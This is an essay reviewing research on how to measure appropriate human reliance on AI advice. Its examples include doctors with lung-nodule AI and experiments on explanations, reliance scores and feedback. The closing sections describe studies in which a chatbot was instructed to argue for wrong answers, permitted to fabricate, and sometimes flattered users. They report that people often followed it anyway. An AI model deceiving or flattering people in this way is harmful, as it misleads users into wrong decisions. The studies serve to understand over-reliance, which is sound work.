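- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark* is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does. To calculate it, researchers rank the cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the human's, and assume that the person follows the AI in the cases at the top of the list.

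The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, 16 in the example, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

*reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)*

*discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)*

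Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. For different ways of handling the 100 disagreements, the expected results are:

| When the doctor follows the AI | Correct decisions | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the 60 routine cases | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| In 60 cases chosen at random | 52 | 76 | 0 | 1.5 |
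| In the 60 routine and 20 of the unusual cases | 68 | 68 | 0.5 | 0 |
| In 80 cases chosen at random | 56 | 68 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Always | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 40 | 40 | 2.25 | 0 |

The doctor who follows the AI in 60 random cases relies on it the right amount but in the wrong cases, and makes only 52 correct decisions. The doctor who follows it in 80 cases, including all the routine ones, relies on it too much but does far better. If the two losses add up to less than 1, the doctor does better than they would by always or never following the AI. In the table, only the doctors with 76 and 68 correct decisions do so.

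Measuring losses in payoffs avoids false alarms about reliance levels that do no harm. If the AI and the human were both guessing, how often the human followed the AI would not affect the expected payoff, so there would be no reason to criticise a reliance level of 90% because a calculation put the ideal at 50%.

The term "appropriate reliance level" is a little misleading. Sixty percent is the right level only for a doctor who can tell which cases are routine. A doctor who can't should always follow the AI until someone explains how to recognise an unusual case, because doing so raises the expected score from 52 to 60. Guo and colleagues would still classify this doctor as over-relying, since 100% is more than 60%.

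The framework also has practical limits, some of which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the decision-maker picks one of the two answers, so it doesn't suit tasks such as estimating a child's bone age, where a radiologist might settle on a figure in between. Discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI or oneself, and the framework doesn't separate the two causes. Researchers also need to know what the person would have answered without the AI to apply the framework.

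### What the losses reveal about earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one of them, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with AI support did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations caused over-reliance.

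The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped hardly at all, and people needed help recognising the questions it was likely to get wrong.

In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than people that even the rational decision-maker gained little from the human answers. We therefore can't infer much about people's judgment from their failure to improve on the AI. However, people who learned how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced its predictions.

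In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some recorded their own prediction before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first apparently helped people with how much to rely on the AI, but didn't help them tell when to rely on it.

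A recent experiment shows why the distinction still matters. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They counted every correct final decision as appropriate reliance. By that measure, appropriate reliance was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall advice and 66.9% among those who also saw explanations and separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications.

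But people hadn't become better at spotting bad advice. They followed correct advice more often (77% compared with 68%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35% compared with 44%), almost exactly as if they had simply agreed with the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues also say this.

Agreeing with the AI more often was a good idea in this experiment, since people who always followed it would have been right 75% of the time, more than any group managed. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time and people had changed their behaviour in the same way, the share of correct decisions would have fallen from about 50% to 46%. The same change in behaviour can therefore look like better or worse reliance, depending on how accurate the researchers make the AI.

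### Judging decisions by what was knowable

Reviewers can also judge a decision directly by asking whether it was defensible on the evidence available at the time. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* for AI systems that manage hospital patients. They turned records of real admissions and some published cases into a series of checkpoints. At each one, the system received only the evidence that doctors could have had by then and decided on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home.

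Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision in a sample of 300 runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The annotators separately rated whether a decision was clinically acceptable and how much harm it could do. The two ratings can differ, because a sensible treatment may still be risky.

The systems often made bad decisions before reaching an acceptable diagnosis. In the main group, 96 patients from the heart department of a Chinese hospital, 24.8% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one clinically unacceptable decision, and 55.2% included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, with a wide margin of error (43% to 67%). Among patients from an American hospital, these shares were 51.0% and 76.2%.

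The final diagnosis was also a poor guide to which system was safer. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its successful runs included a potentially harmful decision. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the main group, made a potentially harmful decision in 35.2% of those successful runs.

The audit assessed the decisions of AI systems, so it provides no evidence about how doctors rely on these systems. But reviewers could use the same method to judge reliance, by looking at what a doctor knew at the time, including the AI's advice, and judging whether following that advice was reasonable.

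Reviewers who judge reliance after the truth is known may be swayed by hindsight, a problem that Chen and colleagues also faced. Everyone who rated the decisions in their study knew the final diagnosis, because it can reveal dangers that doctors overlooked. A language model also rated all the decisions, and its instructions included rules against hindsight bias, such as not penalising a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. These rules may well help, but people find it hard to ignore an answer they already know. Hiding the diagnosis from half of the reviewers and comparing the two groups' ratings would be a simple way to test whether knowing it affects their judgment.

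The other problem is that reviewers disagree. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. A figure such as 55.2% therefore depends heavily on who the reviewers are. Outcome grading has an advantage here because a biopsy result leaves less room for argument.

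### Where do the probabilities come from?

The obvious weakness of strategy grading is that someone has to measure figures such as the 80% and the 30%. To find out that the AI is right in 80% of routine disagreements, a hospital has to collect such disagreements and learn the truth about each one. This would be especially hard for the imaginary system that is 99.999% accurate. To show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one error in 100,000 cases, researchers would have to check about 300,000 cases without finding an error. They would also need labels more reliable than almost any in medicine.

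Strategy grading still requires the truth, but about a class of earlier patients rather than the patient in front of the doctor. This is much more practical, because a hospital can spend a year finding out what happened to past patients but can't wait a year before each decision. However, past data have faults, such as selective labels, that carry over into the assessment of the doctor.

The harder problem is to choose the class, because every patient belongs to many. Suppose that 10 of the 40 unusual disagreements involve nodules with a smooth edge, and that the AI is right in 9 of those 10 but in only 3 of the other 30. For a patient with such a nodule, the verdict depends on which cases the hospital counts as similar:

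| Class of earlier disagreements | AI right | Appropriate choice |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | Follow the AI |
| The 40 unusual ones | 30% | Override it |
| The 10 unusual ones with a smooth edge | 90% | Follow the AI |

All three percentages are correct, so the data alone can't show which one to use when judging whether the doctor relied on the AI appropriately. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

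The narrowest class uses the most information about the patient, but it may contain too few cases to give a reliable estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose a hospital divides 200 unusual cases into 20 groups of ten, and the AI has a 30% chance of being right on each case. There is about a 60% chance that the AI will be right six or more times in at least one group. The hospital would then tell its doctors to follow the AI in a group where they should override it.

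In the extreme, every patient is a separate class. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem in their reanalyses, where nearly every case was unique. If each case counts as its own class, the "rational" decision-maker learns from the data who was right in every case and never makes an avoidable mistake, so doctors are again graded on outcomes instead of strategy. The benchmark for the 100 disagreements would then be 100 instead of 76, and a doctor using the best possible policy would appear to have a discrimination loss of 0.6.

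Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they use an algorithm to group similar cases, and they choose the number of groups by testing whether the estimates hold for cases that weren't used to form them. Their main figures use the upper limit, so they probably exaggerate discrimination loss, including on the law school questions. They report that their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with grouped cases. Testing on new cases helps avoid groups that are too small, but someone still has to decide which features make two cases similar.

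Hullman and colleagues describe a related limit of conformal prediction. This method gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that, say, 95% of such lists will include the right one. The guarantee applies to patients on average, so the lists could include the right diagnosis for 99% of the four-fifths of patients who have common conditions but only 79% of the rest. Some researchers have described such guarantees as personalised, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can guarantee the figure for each patient without further assumptions about the data. Guarantees for particular groups are possible but require more data.

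### Whose information should count?

Fok and Weld recognise that any expectation depends on the information used to form it, and they list several kinds of information it could be based on. The simplest is past performance, where the person follows the AI if it has been right more often than they have. Following the AI on this basis can never do better than the AI alone, which is why the rational baseline in the example is only 60.

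People can better judge when to rely on an AI by also considering the case at hand. Fok and Weld compare this to a photographer who normally leaves the camera's exposure on automatic but overrides it in snow, where it tends to be wrong. People can also consider what the AI recommends. If a system rarely raises a false alarm but often misses cancers, a doctor might accept its warnings and check only the cases it marks as clear. The doctor can also take the AI's explanation into account if it helps verify the answer.

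A doctor may also know things that aren't in any database. Hullman and colleagues point out that a probability can be perfectly calibrated on the information the model has and still mislead someone who knows more. Suppose a doctor overrides the AI because of something the patient said. A reviewer who has only the scan and the score will group the case with routine ones, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and conclude that the doctor under-relied, without knowing whether the doctor had an excellent reason or only a hunch.

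To estimate how good such judgments are, a hospital needs records of what doctors would have decided without the AI. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also bases its benchmark for appropriate reliance on independent human and AI decisions about representative cases. Independent human decisions become hard to collect once every doctor sees the AI's score first. The DOLCE study avoids this by having clinicians record a plan before they see the score. Even so, an average over many clinicians may be unfair to a particular one. In the unusual cases, an experienced radiologist might be right to override the AI while a trainee should follow it.

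Reviewers should judge separately whether the doctor should have looked for more information. A doctor who didn't know about an old scan may have followed the AI's advice reasonably, given what they knew. But if the scan was one click away, the failure came earlier, when the doctor didn't open it. Reviewers should judge that choice by whether the information was worth the effort of getting it. Chen and colleagues' audit covers such failures because its reviewers also rated what the systems left undone. In the main group, the most common kind of failure was omitting an urgent action.

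Strategy grading is still not arbitrary. In many cases, every sensible choice of class leads to the same verdict, as with the person who is right 60% of the time and the system that is almost never wrong. When reasonable classes lead to different verdicts, as they do for the smooth-edged nodule, reviewers should say which class they used and avoid blaming a doctor who had good reason to use another.

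Some advice has no suitable class. For example, nobody can estimate how often a language model gives the right advice about moving closer to an ailing parent if there is no way to establish whether the people who moved were right to do so. A person deciding whether to follow that advice can still examine the reasons given for it, but neither standard can show whether following it was appropriate.

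## How can an experiment test reliance that its participants cannot check?

A doctor who sees a new lung nodule may wait a year or more to learn whether it is cancer. A researcher can avoid this wait by showing participants the scan of an earlier patient whose diagnosis is now confirmed, along with the AI system's prediction but not the diagnosis. The participants are then about as uncertain as a doctor would be at work, but the researcher knows the answer and can score how they use the prediction.

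### Two answers to each question

Researchers can learn little about reliance from a participant's final answer alone. If a participant and the AI system both call a nodule benign, the participant may have followed the advice or may have already thought so. Most researchers therefore ask for two answers, one before the participant sees the AI's advice and one after. Psychologists had already used this procedure to study how people take advice from other people.

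The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Unclear |
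| Right | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Unclear |

Schemmer and colleagues count only the first four. In the others, the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so a participant who then changed it followed neither the AI nor their own first judgment.

This works well for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same, but less well when there are more options. A doctor who drops one wrong diagnosis for a different wrong one suggested by the AI has clearly relied on it, but the case falls in the "wrong, wrong, wrong" row and isn't counted.

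### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four informative combinations into two scores, an idea that first appeared in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022):

*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the participant corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers that the participant kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice*

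Suppose a participant judges 100 scans and gets 60 right alone, while the AI gets 75 right. On 30 scans the participant is wrong and the AI is right. The participant switches to the AI's answer on 18 of them, so relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.6. On 15 others the participant is right and the AI is wrong. The participant keeps the right answer on 6 of them, so relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.4.

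If the participant never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, they end with 69 right answers (the 45 that both got right from the start, plus 18, plus 6). That is better than the participant alone but worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the participant would have to keep more right answers despite wrong advice (here 6) than they lose by refusing right advice (here 12).

It is tempting to read 0.6 as fairly good and 0.4 as fairly poor, but the two scores mean little separately. This participant switched on 18 of 30 scans when the advice was right, and on 9 of 15 when it was wrong. Both are 60%, so the participant showed no discrimination at all and could have decided by rolling a die. The same is true whenever the two scores add up to 1. A person who always switches scores 1 and 0, and a person who never switches scores 0 and 1. Only a sum above 1 is a sign that someone can tell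 right advice from wrong. (Guo and colleagues' loss measures also separate how much people rely on an AI from when they do, but in terms of payoffs.)

A perfect participant would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice, because some AI errors are random.

### Other ways to label the same behaviour

Researchers have not settled on these scores. For their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases, got 729 results and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and another ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final answer with the advice and ignores the person's first answer. The other two used a "dominance" view, which measures whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

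The same behaviour produces very different rates under the two definitions. In the example with 100 scans, the AI is wrong on 25, and the participant ends up with its wrong answer on 19. They gave up a right answer on 9 of these, and both were wrong from the start on the other 10. Over-reliance is 76% (19 of 25) under the traditional view and 60% (9 of 15) under Schemmer and colleagues' method. Under-reliance is 16% (12 of the 75 scans on which the AI was right) and 40% (12 of 30), respectively. A reader who compared two papers without checking the definitions could conclude that one group trusted the AI far too much and the other was fairly sceptical.

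Schemmer and colleagues measure influence better, because the AI did not mislead someone who was already wrong. But the ten cases they leave out can still involve harm. A doctor who wrongly thinks a nodule is benign might have ordered a biopsy to be safe, but may decide against it because the AI also predicts that the nodule is benign.

The dominance view has names for all eight combinations, but they are confusing. Correcting a mistake by following correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", although in the other two views "over-reliance" refers only to errors.

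Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and nearly half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. Most measured reliance in a single session, so they can't show how reliance changes as people get used to a system. Raees and Papangelis also found little work on generative AI output, for which there is often no single right answer to withhold from participants.

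### Testing an explanation

Schemmer and colleagues used their two scores to test whether explanations help. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The labels were reliable because earlier researchers had hired crowd workers to write the fake reviews. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the AI's advice. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its advice. Participants earned 12 cents for each right answer, but they learned which answers were right only for two practice reviews.

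| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Right answers before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Right answers after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People in that group kept 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but they also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right. This suggests that they mostly stuck with their first answers, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that they were good at recognising wrong advice.

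The group given highlighted words as explanations did a little better, switching to the AI's answer in 39% of cases when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations can't simply have made people follow the AI more, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence, because the 2-point fall has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Accuracy is better evidence. After advice, it rose by 2.5 points in the group with explanations and fell by 1.6 points in the other, a difference that would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). So the explanations probably helped slightly, on a task where people did barely better than random guessing.

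With 16 reviews, each of a participant's scores is based on only about four cases, so a single answer can change a score by 25 points. Group averages are much more reliable.

### How often the AI should be wrong

The AI in the hotel experiment was right about 86% of reviews overall, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. They did this because the AI would have made only about two errors in 16 random reviews, and a typical participant would have been right about only one of those, which is too few to calculate a useful self-reliance score.

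This also changes which behaviour works well. If people are right 55% of the time, the AI is right 86% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the AI is right in 83% of their disagreements, so following it is sensible. In the experiment, the AI was right in only about 45% of disagreements, so a participant who always followed it would have done worse than one who ignored it. Participants did not know how accurate the AI was and had no way to find out.

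The two scores make it possible to correct for this, which is a good reason to report both. If people switched at the same rates as in the experiment but the AI was right 86% of the time, their accuracy would rise from 55% to about 64% with advice alone, and to about 68% with highlighted words. Both are far below the 86% they would get by always following the AI. On these figures, under-reliance is a much larger problem than the missing explanations. However, the experiment can't show whether people would switch more often if the AI gave them fewer strange answers, and they might well do so.

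Researchers also have to withhold feedback during the task, to match the situation of a doctor who learns patients' outcomes a year later. If participants learned after each review whether the AI had been right, they could soon estimate its accuracy and perhaps notice which reviews it tends to get wrong.

### The cost of asking twice

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's prediction changes the task. People may become attached to the answer they gave, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the low relative AI reliance in their experiment. In real work, people often see the AI's score together with the case rather than after they have answered.

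Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reanalysed an experiment in which people identified everyday pictures, such as animals and vehicles. Some people answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw it immediately. Those who answered alone first followed the AI less often, and their final answers were less accurate.

A one-step experiment avoids this problem, but researchers can't tell from it what each participant would have answered without the AI. They can have a separate group do the task alone, which shows how accurate people are on average but not which individuals changed their minds. The two-step design is better for finding out whether advice changed someone's answer, and the one-step design is better for estimating how people would behave with a tool that shows its prediction straight away. A hospital that plans to buy such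 a tool should look for results from both designs.

### Labels and the lung-nodule experiments

A withheld answer is only useful if it is right. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, but a random 5% of the withheld answers are wrong. The researcher will then count about 14 AI errors. In four or five of these, nearly a third, the AI was right and the withheld answer was wrong. The researcher would count a participant who followed the AI's advice in those cases as over-relying, even though the advice was good.

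The problem gets worse as AI improves. If the AI is right on 98 of the 100 cases and the labels have not improved, the researcher will count about seven AI errors, but roughly five of them will be mistakes in the labels. An experiment on over-reliance would then mostly test whether participants make the same mistakes as the labellers.

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) show a good way to avoid this. They tested 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital on CT scans of 30 lung nodules, 15 of them malignant. Pathologists had confirmed every malignant nodule from surgically removed tissue. Every benign nodule had gone three years without a clinically significant change, a much stricter requirement than the DOLCE study's 12 months. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 nodules, and participants who used it knew it could be wrong.

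Strict labels limit which patients can be included. A patient who was too frail for surgery or stopped coming for scans never gets a label good enough for the test. Those patients may be the ones whose doctors most need advice. But the hospital's panel chose ten easy, ten medium and ten hard cases, so the test wasn't limited to obvious ones.

For some questions, no such label exists. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, three car experts supplied the answers without seeing the AI's advice. Their answers were probably the best standard available, but disagreeing with three experts about a fair price is not the same kind of mistake as missing a cancer.

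### Testing training

He and colleagues used their scans to test a form of training. In the first of their two experiments, 336 novices attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In half of the workshops, the instructor's cases came with the AI's output: an outline of the nodule, a probability of cancer and measurements such as its volume. The novices then diagnosed the 30 test scans, again with or without the AI. This gave four groups of 84:

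| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% right | 75.5% right |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% right | 81.3% right |

The workshop with AI helped people in both versions of the test. But even the best group was slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 83.3% of the scans.

He and colleagues compared the two groups that had the AI during the test to see whether the workshop had also taught people when to follow it. People from the AI workshop disagreed with the AI less often than the other group when it was right (16% of the time, compared with 23%) and about as often when it was wrong (66% and 67%). They accepted more good advice and about as much bad advice, as we would expect if they had become better at telling the two apart.

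The AI was wrong on only five scans, so the second comparison could easily look different with another five. The novices also gave only one answer per scan, so we can't tell whether the advice changed their answers. The AI workshop made people better at diagnosing nodules without help, so they would have agreed with right advice more often even if they had learned nothing about the AI.

He and colleagues report a stronger result when they treat the AI as predicting cancer only if its probability is at least 95%. With that cutoff, people from the AI workshop overrode wrong advice more often than the others (81% compared with 71%). I would not put much weight on this, because the stricter cutoff counts 13 of the 30 predictions as errors instead of five. The additional errors are cancers to which the AI gave a probability between 50% and 95%. A novice who saw 90% and diagnosed cancer would count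 as having overridden the AI, even though a 90% probability supports that diagnosis.

### How the mix of patients changes the verdict

In the same experiment, novices from the ordinary workshop who had the AI during the test found fewer of the cancers than those who did not (71% compared with 79%). Accuracy alone hides this result, because the novices with the AI also raised far fewer false alarms and so were more accurate overall.

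Whether that is an improvement depends on the losses and on the patients. Take the losses used earlier, 100 units for a missed cancer and 20 for needless surgery, and assume that every diagnosis of cancer leads to surgery. The published averages then imply roughly the following:

| | Without AI | With AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 21% | 29% |
| Benign nodules diagnosed as cancer | 43% | 20% |
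| Loss per 100 patients if half have cancer | 1,490 | 1,670 |
| Loss per 100 patients if 5% have cancer | 930 | 520 |

With the experiment's mix of patients, the AI did harm, although it raised accuracy by almost 8 points. With a mix closer to that of an ordinary hospital, where at least 95% of nodules are benign, the AI would have cut the loss nearly in half. The second calculation assumes that novices would make each kind of error as often as they did in the test, which is doubtful because people who rarely see a cancer may become less inclined to diagnose one. Still, an experiment with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can't settle on its own whether a hospital should use the tool.

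### The same score from opposite behaviour

Two people who follow an AI equally often can differ greatly in accuracy, as in the example of the 100 disagreements. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people can also be equally accurate while relying on the AI very differently, which makes the share of right decisions a poor measure of reliance. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow it half of the time, whether or not it is right. They are then right half of the time. One explanation of the AI's predictions makes them more critical. They now follow the AI in only 30% of cases, always when it is right, and they catch every error but also reject a lot of good advice. Another explanation makes them follow it in 90% of cases and override it only when it is right. Accuracy is 60% with either explanation, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would rate them equally good.

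People can also become more accurate without learning anything about when the AI is wrong. If *f* is the share of advice that a person follows and *a* is the AI's accuracy, then for someone with no discrimination:

*expected accuracy = fa + (1 − f)(1 − a)*

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows a random 70% of its advice will be right 58% of the time. Their accuracy rises by 4 percentage points for every additional 10% of the advice they follow, up to the AI's 70%. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often will therefore look like an improvement, as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

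The formula closely fits Mishra and colleagues' experiment, in which people became more accurate by agreeing with the AI more often, not by spotting more of its errors. The AI combined information from photographs and technical specifications. People who saw only its overall advice followed it 65% of the time, while those who also saw explanations and the separate assessments followed it 74% of the time. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this increase alone should raise accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, close to the actual rise of 5.1.

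Showing the separate assessments made people more compliant only when the photographs and the specifications led the AI to the same conclusion. In those trials, people accepted correct advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) and caught fewer errors (25%, down from 38%). When the two assessments conflicted, people behaved almost exactly as if they had not seen them.

Mishra and colleagues arranged the trials so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. People who thought agreement made the AI more likely to be right were therefore mistaken, but nobody had told them so and they got no feedback. In many real systems, conflicting assessments probably do go with more errors. A participant who reasonably expects the same in the experiment will look gullible because of how the researchers chose the cars. The experiment shows convincingly that agreement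 persuades people, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to rely on agreement in other settings.

### A high score for ignoring the AI

Relative self-reliance can mislead in the other direction. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or the tropical disease dengue fever. Each person worked with two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, a problem called class imbalance. The second system diagnosed dengue far too often.

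The researchers chose 60 cases for each system, exactly half of which the system got right, so any difference in reliance had to come from the kinds of cases and errors, not from how many errors people saw.

| | Balanced system | Dengue-heavy system |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.58 | 0.75 |

People resisted most of the biased system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted only 12% of its useful corrections, but gave up 25% of their right answers when it was wrong. With the balanced system, they accepted 55% of the useful corrections and gave up 42% of their right answers, so they were somewhat more likely to follow its advice when it was right. A researcher who reported only relative self-reliance could conclude that people were better at resisting wrong advice from the biased system, and would miss that they also resisted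 most of its useful corrections.

von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias and stopped listening, even when the system was right. That is plausible, and it would be a real cost of biased training data. But participants had also read that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. The cases they then saw included a great many dengue patients, especially with the biased system. Someone who believed the instructions had an excellent reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, and the researchers scored that person as under-relying whenever the imaginary patient turned out to have it.

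## What do people go by when they get no feedback?

A doctor who has to wait a year for a diagnosis still has to decide how much to rely on the AI system for other patients in the meantime. The doctor may judge the system by how convincing its answers sound or how often they match the doctor's own. Experiments suggest that people use both clues, and that neither works well on questions they find hard.

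### An assistant that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people notice that a chatbot keeps giving them bad advice. In their first experiment, 123 American psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. The questions were tricky, and the students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. The students had read only that "the advisor" might not always be correct.

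On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students answered again and then learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, which the students had felt unsure about, the assistant always disagreed with them, and the researchers recorded how often the students switched to its answer. A second experiment with 128 other students was the same, except that nobody learned the correct answers.

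| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students were equally likely to adopt an assistant's answer whether its record was perfect or very poor. Feedback helped, but 61% of the students still adopted the answer of an assistant they knew had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that students this unsure would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance.

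Following the assistant on the fifth question did no harm on average, because the researchers had arranged for it to be right for about half of the students regardless of its record. In the group with feedback, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. Students who had seen the assistant get all four earlier questions right had good reason to follow it, and 96% of them did when it argued for a false answer. Outcome grading counts this as over-reliance, though their choice is hard to fault under strategy grading.

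### When people felt sure of their answer

So many students switched in the second experiment that a difference between the groups would have been hard to see. A third experiment, with 420 students, avoided this problem. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random for the first time. Instead of a conversation, half of the students got a one-line hint that named "the correct answer" without giving reasons.

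| Assistant's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison included only 97 students, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way. A good record might therefore still help a little without feedback, but far less than the 46 points it added with feedback.

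Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it, rather than gaining it over time. This fits the first two experiments, where feedback barely changed the reliable assistant's influence but greatly reduced the unreliable one's. It fits the third less well, because the reliable assistant persuaded 67% of students with feedback and only 38% without it, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. People who are unsure seem to follow an assistant they know nothing about, while people who are sure of an answer are much more willing to give it up once they have seen the assistant proved right.

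Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% vs. 17%), but a good record also made hints more persuasive when students got feedback. The students may have learned whether the assistant's answers were reliable without building a relationship with it.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

People had some ability to resist false arguments. In students' first conversations in the first two experiments, when the assistant had no track record yet, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. The third experiment did not clearly replicate this difference. In its conversations without feedback, the figures were 65% and 59%.

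Across the researchers' four experiments combined, true claims had an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their own answer and 1 point among those who were 50% confident. Most of this advantage came from people who were confidently right and therefore hard to persuade otherwise. With hints, true answers had no advantage, so people seem to need an argument in which they can find a fault.

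Students who resisted an assistant's false arguments were no less likely to follow it later. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors than the others (3 compared with 4 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all of the assistants equally often on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

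Flattery may have persuaded people more than a good record did. When the assistant's first message flattered people, they were more likely to agree with it in the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more questions right but were no harder to persuade. Students who said they enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

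### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online, some people got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant. Everyone who got advice also got feedback. Over the five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half of the time. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers (51% compared with 45%).

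This does not show that people trust AI more than they trust other people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, and about half of those talking to a person thought it was an AI. The human advisers also had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, often one they did not understand or believe. Even when that answer was right, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A doctor who consults a colleague would normally hear better arguments.

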